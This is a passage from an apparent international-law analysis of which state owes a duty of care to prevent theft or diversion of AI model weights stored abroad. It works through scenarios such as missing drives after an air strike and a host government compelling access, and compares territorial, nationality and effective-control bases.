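A could say that it had acted on the warning. G42 announced in late 2023 that it was cutting ties with its Chinese suppliers. Fortune (2024) reported that the following June, Tarun Chhabra, a White House adviser, welcomed Microsoft's investment in G42 because the investment had pushed out Huawei. This is good evidence that A can change a foreign partner's conduct without legal power over that partner. But due diligence would also require A to check periodically that the change had lasted, since a company can resume old contacts once it has what it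 wanted.

### Missing drives after a bombing

An air strike hits the data center in C, and everyone leaves. When staff return, some of the storage drives are gone.

The territorial basis places the duty on C, and effective control normally does too. After the 2026 attacks on Gulf data centers, a host in that region could not claim that a strike was unforeseeable. C could have ordered the operator to plan for an evacuation and keep an off-site list of the drives. C's police could have closed the roads and searched vehicles.

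C may have no control while the attack continues. Its police cannot stand guard in a building still under fire, and due diligence would not require them to protect drives while people are trapped inside. E would have a stronger complaint about the lack of a plan before the strike, or about the site being left unguarded once it was safe to return.

Drives that survive need secure storage. According to Data Center Dynamics, someone stole SAP's drives after they had been moved out of the data center to an unsecured building in the same complex. A repair crew could easily make a similar mistake by leaving drives in a nearby office.

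On the nationality basis, the duty falls on A or B, neither of which can act at the site during an emergency. But they may have had the best chance to make the theft harmless. B could have ordered the provider to encrypt every drive, and A could have ordered the developer to keep the keys in another country. The thief would then have no usable weights. This protection fails for an air-gapped system, because the thief can take the keys along with the drives.

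After the strike, B can also make the provider tell C's police which drives are missing, which C may be unable to work out from the wreckage. The provider could find this difficult. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that Amazon Web Services described structural damage to its Gulf facilities and water damage from firefighting. The company's statements there concern lost data, not missing drives. But in a building in that condition, an operator without a good list of its drives could not easily tell a destroyed drive from a stolen one.

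The state that carried out the strike may be responsible for the damage, but it would not normally be responsible for a looter's theft unless it had planned the strike to make the theft possible.

### An order from C's government

C's government orders the operator to give it access to the weights, and the operator complies.

A government's order is the state's own conduct, so it doesn't matter whether C took enough care to prevent it. The order may have been lawful if C never promised A to leave the weights alone, but C would still owe E a duty over the copy it had taken. If a ministry stored the weights carelessly and criminals stole them, the territorial basis would apply to C in the usual way.

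The diligence question concerns A, which let the weights go to C. Both the developer's nationality and effective control point to A, because it could have stopped the transfer. If B is a different country, it had a smaller role. It could have forbidden the provider's headquarters to hand over decrypted weights, but the provider's employees in C would then have had to disobey one of the two governments, and B could not have protected them from arrest by C's police.

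#### Whether A should have let the weights go

C's order does not by itself show that A was careless. Almost any government can give orders to companies on its territory. If A were at fault whenever a host gave such an order, it could avoid the risk only by keeping all dangerous models at home. Other countries would then lose access to models that their hospitals and companies need.

A fairer test would consider what A knew, or should have found out, when it allowed the transfer. Warning signs would include a law in C that lets ministers demand any data they want, a record of using such powers against other companies, an earlier request by C for the weights that was refused, and C's reluctance to sign an agreement against compelled access. A signed agreement would help A's defence unless C had broken similar promises before.

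Disagreement among A's own officials could also become evidence. When the United States approved tens of thousands of advanced chips for G42 and the Saudi company Humain in November 2025, parts of its defence and security establishment were upset. A former senior official told Middle East Eye that the UAE was unlikely to be loyal to the United States. This was one person's opinion about a chip export and doesn't prove anything about Emirati intentions. But if specialists in A had objected in writing to a transfer of weights on similar grounds, E would want to know why their government overruled them.

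A also had options short of refusal. It could have required the developer to keep the encryption keys in A, so that an order in C would produce only encrypted files. Or it could have allowed an older model and held back the dangerous one. After the order, A could tell the developer to withhold the keys and stop the service. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic shows that such an instruction can take effect within hours, but it would not protect weights that C had already copied.

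These precautions are least effective when a partner in C has an air-gapped copy and the keys on site. A would therefore be most at fault if it approved that arrangement for a dangerous model without a promise from C and despite clear signs that C wanted the model for itself. If C used the model to attack E, E's main complaint would still be against C.

There is no known case of a host government compelling access to a foreign developer's weights, so this test has no precedent behind it.

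### Where the bases agree and where they part

| Case | Territorial | Developer's nationality | Provider's nationality | Effective control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The building owner's employee takes a copy | C | A | B | C |
| Intruders use the provider's systems in B | C, and B for the systems on its soil | A | B | B |
| A partner in C passes the weights to D | C | A | No separate provider, or C if the partner counts as one | A before delivery, C afterwards |
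| Drives go missing after a bombing | C | A | B | C, with a possible gap during the attack |
| C's government compels access | C, but only for the security of the copy it takes | A | B | A before the transfer, and later if the keys are still in A |

Territory and effective control give the same result for the dishonest employee and the missing drives, and mostly the same result for the partner. In these cases, prevention means checking people and guarding a building. The two bases give different results for remote intrusions, which C cannot see, and for compelled access, where C is itself the threat.

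The developer's nationality always leads to A, but A is best placed to protect the weights only before they leave or while its developer holds the keys. The provider's nationality leads to the same state as effective control in only one case, the intrusion through B. B still matters because such an intrusion could expose the weights in every country where the provider operates.

Much of the disagreement disappears when A and B are the same country. If an American developer rents from an American provider, both nationality bases point to the United States, leaving a choice between the United States and the host. Effective control then favours the host for the dishonest employee and the missing drives, and the United States for the remote intrusion. For compelled access, it favours the United States until the developer can no longer reach the weights.

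The bases differ most when three companies from three countries are involved. Suppose the owner's employee can copy the weights only because the provider left a cabinet unlocked and the developer did not encrypt the drives. C, B and A could each have prevented the theft by requiring one more precaution, but a basis that gives the whole duty to one of them excuses the other two.

### The four tests

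A good basis should always identify a responsible state that has both the power and an incentive to act. The duty should also be hard for that state or its companies to shift by reorganising on paper. The table gives a judgment for each combination.

| Test | Territorial | Developer's nationality | Provider's nationality | Effective control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies a state in every case | Yes, but with little use when C compels access | Yes | No, not when a partner runs the model alone | Usually, if someone knows who holds the keys |
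| Power to act | Strong at the site, weak over remote systems | Strong before transfer, then dependent on the keys | Strong over the provider's systems, weak at the site | Strong |
| Incentive to act | Strong while C needs foreign companies, absent if C wants the weights | Strong against rivals, weaker for harm elsewhere | Moderate | Varies with the state |
| Resistance to restructuring | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Moderate |

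#### Identifying a state

The developer's nationality most reliably identifies a responsible state, because a closed model has a developer even when nobody knows where all the copies are. This helps E, which may find a stolen model long before it finds the data center. The territorial basis works only after investigators have traced the leak to C. If the developer kept unmarked copies in several countries, E might know that some host had failed without knowing which.

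Effective control requires even more information, and E would depend on the governments it was accusing to obtain it.

#### Power

Effective control does well on power because it selects the state that has power. This makes the test slightly unfair to the other bases, and a supporter of territory could object that power over most of the site matters more than power over one account. The objection is convincing for physical theft but fails for the provider's remote systems, where C might guard the site very well and still be unable to detect the weights leaving.

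A's power depends heavily on timing. A government that can block a transfer may have no influence over an air-gapped copy a few days later.

#### Incentives

Hosts that want foreign data centers have a strong commercial reason to protect them. The UAE lobbied Washington for AI chips and wants OpenAI as a tenant of its planned campus. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that nobody had signed a lease more than a year after the campus was announced. A host still looking for tenants can't risk a reputation for losing their models. This incentive would weaken if the tenants had nowhere else to go, and it disappears when C's government wants a copy of the weights.

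A's incentive is strongest when the likely thief is a rival. The American measures on weights and models in 2025 and 2026 aimed to protect American security and would have helped other countries only as a side effect. If the model were more dangerous to E than to A, A might prefer to let its developer earn money abroad. B has a similar conflict, because strict rules could drive customers away from its provider. The law on the Pentagon's cloud passed after journalists exposed a danger to B's own military, so it is weak evidence that B would act for someone else.

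Most of the damage from a leaked model may fall on countries that had no say in where it was stored, and none of the four bases solves this problem. A legal duty is useful partly because it gives A, B and C a reason to consider those countries.

#### Restructuring

Restructuring avoids the duty only if the duty moves while the danger stays in place. Moving a data center from C to another country transfers the territorial duty to the new host, but also gives that host the power to inspect the building. C cannot easily lose the duty while the building remains in its territory. It can promise another state not to inspect the building, but that promise does not bind E.

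Nationality is easier to change on paper, especially for a provider, which can hold its machines through a local subsidiary. If the rule also took into account who controls the company, as seabed law does, many such moves by a developer would not get around it.

Moving the keys changes who can prevent a theft, so the duty should move with them. But a developer could then avoid oversight by moving the keys to a country with no competent regulator, unless State A has to approve the move first.

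G42's break with its Chinese suppliers, by contrast, left its nationality, buildings and owners unchanged but, if G42 kept its word, lowered the risk of handing it sensitive technology. Under the territorial and nationality bases, the same duties would apply before and after the break. The change could affect only how much care A and C had to take.
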